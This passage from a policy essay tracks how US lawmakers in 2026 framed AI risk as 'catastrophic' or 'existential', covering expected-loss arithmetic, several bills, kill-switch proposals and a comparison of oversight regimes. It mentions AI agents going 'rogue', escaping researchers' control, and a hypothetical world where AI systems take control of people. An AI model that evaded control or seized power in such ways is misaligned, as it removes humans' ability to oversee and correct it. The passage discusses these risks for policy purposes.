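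The definition doesn't specify whose lives the auditor should count, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $1 trillion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. At $7 million a life, the expected loss is about $23 billion (3,300 lives) if the auditor counts only the 330 million Americans, and $560 billion (80,000 lives) if the auditor counts all 8 billion people. The model passes in both cases. But if the auditor also counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss is 100 billion lives, which no commercial benefit could outweigh.

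The best practical reply to the complaint is that "catastrophic" covers misuse as well as loss of control, so people who disagree about machines taking over can vote for the same bill, and a court can apply it. The word also isn't what makes a law weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, a problem that adding the word "extinction" would not have fixed.

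Still, the reply works better for a statute than for public debate. A legal definition needs to be provable, but a politician explaining why the law exists can say what the worst outcome would be.

### Autumn 2026

Politicians and campaigners did begin to use the word "existential". On 13 September 2026, the California senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had heard about "the existential threat to humankind for years" from AI companies and their staff. He also mentioned researchers losing control of "rogue" AI agents.

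Three days later a coalition warned the leaders of the Senate that leading AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), uses both labels but presents existential risk as less certain. Besides expected signatories such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the coalition included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. It asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and neither request depends on the risks being existential.

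On 23 September lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence. The Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). A Democratic and a Republican congressman had already proposed a kill switch in July, which *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes as a measure for AI systems that can cause "catastrophic harm".

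By early December, three more comprehensive bills were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
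| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before release |

Schiff, who had written of an existential threat, sponsors the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors had outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), comes closest to addressing the fear behind the word "existential". It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that the government could, in effect, ban AI research done entirely by AI systems.

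Officials have therefore adopted only some of the vocabulary of the public warnings. "Superintelligence", "kill switch" and "rogue" have entered politics, and all describe the hazard or a means of controlling it. Officials still mostly use "catastrophic" for the outcome. When the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan in October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it as a framework for "catastrophic" risks. Congress could use the legal definition of existential risk in the 2022 Act, but that definition covers only extinction. It would exclude a world in which AI systems had taken control but kept people alive, which is one of the outcomes that limits on AI development and kill switches are meant to prevent.
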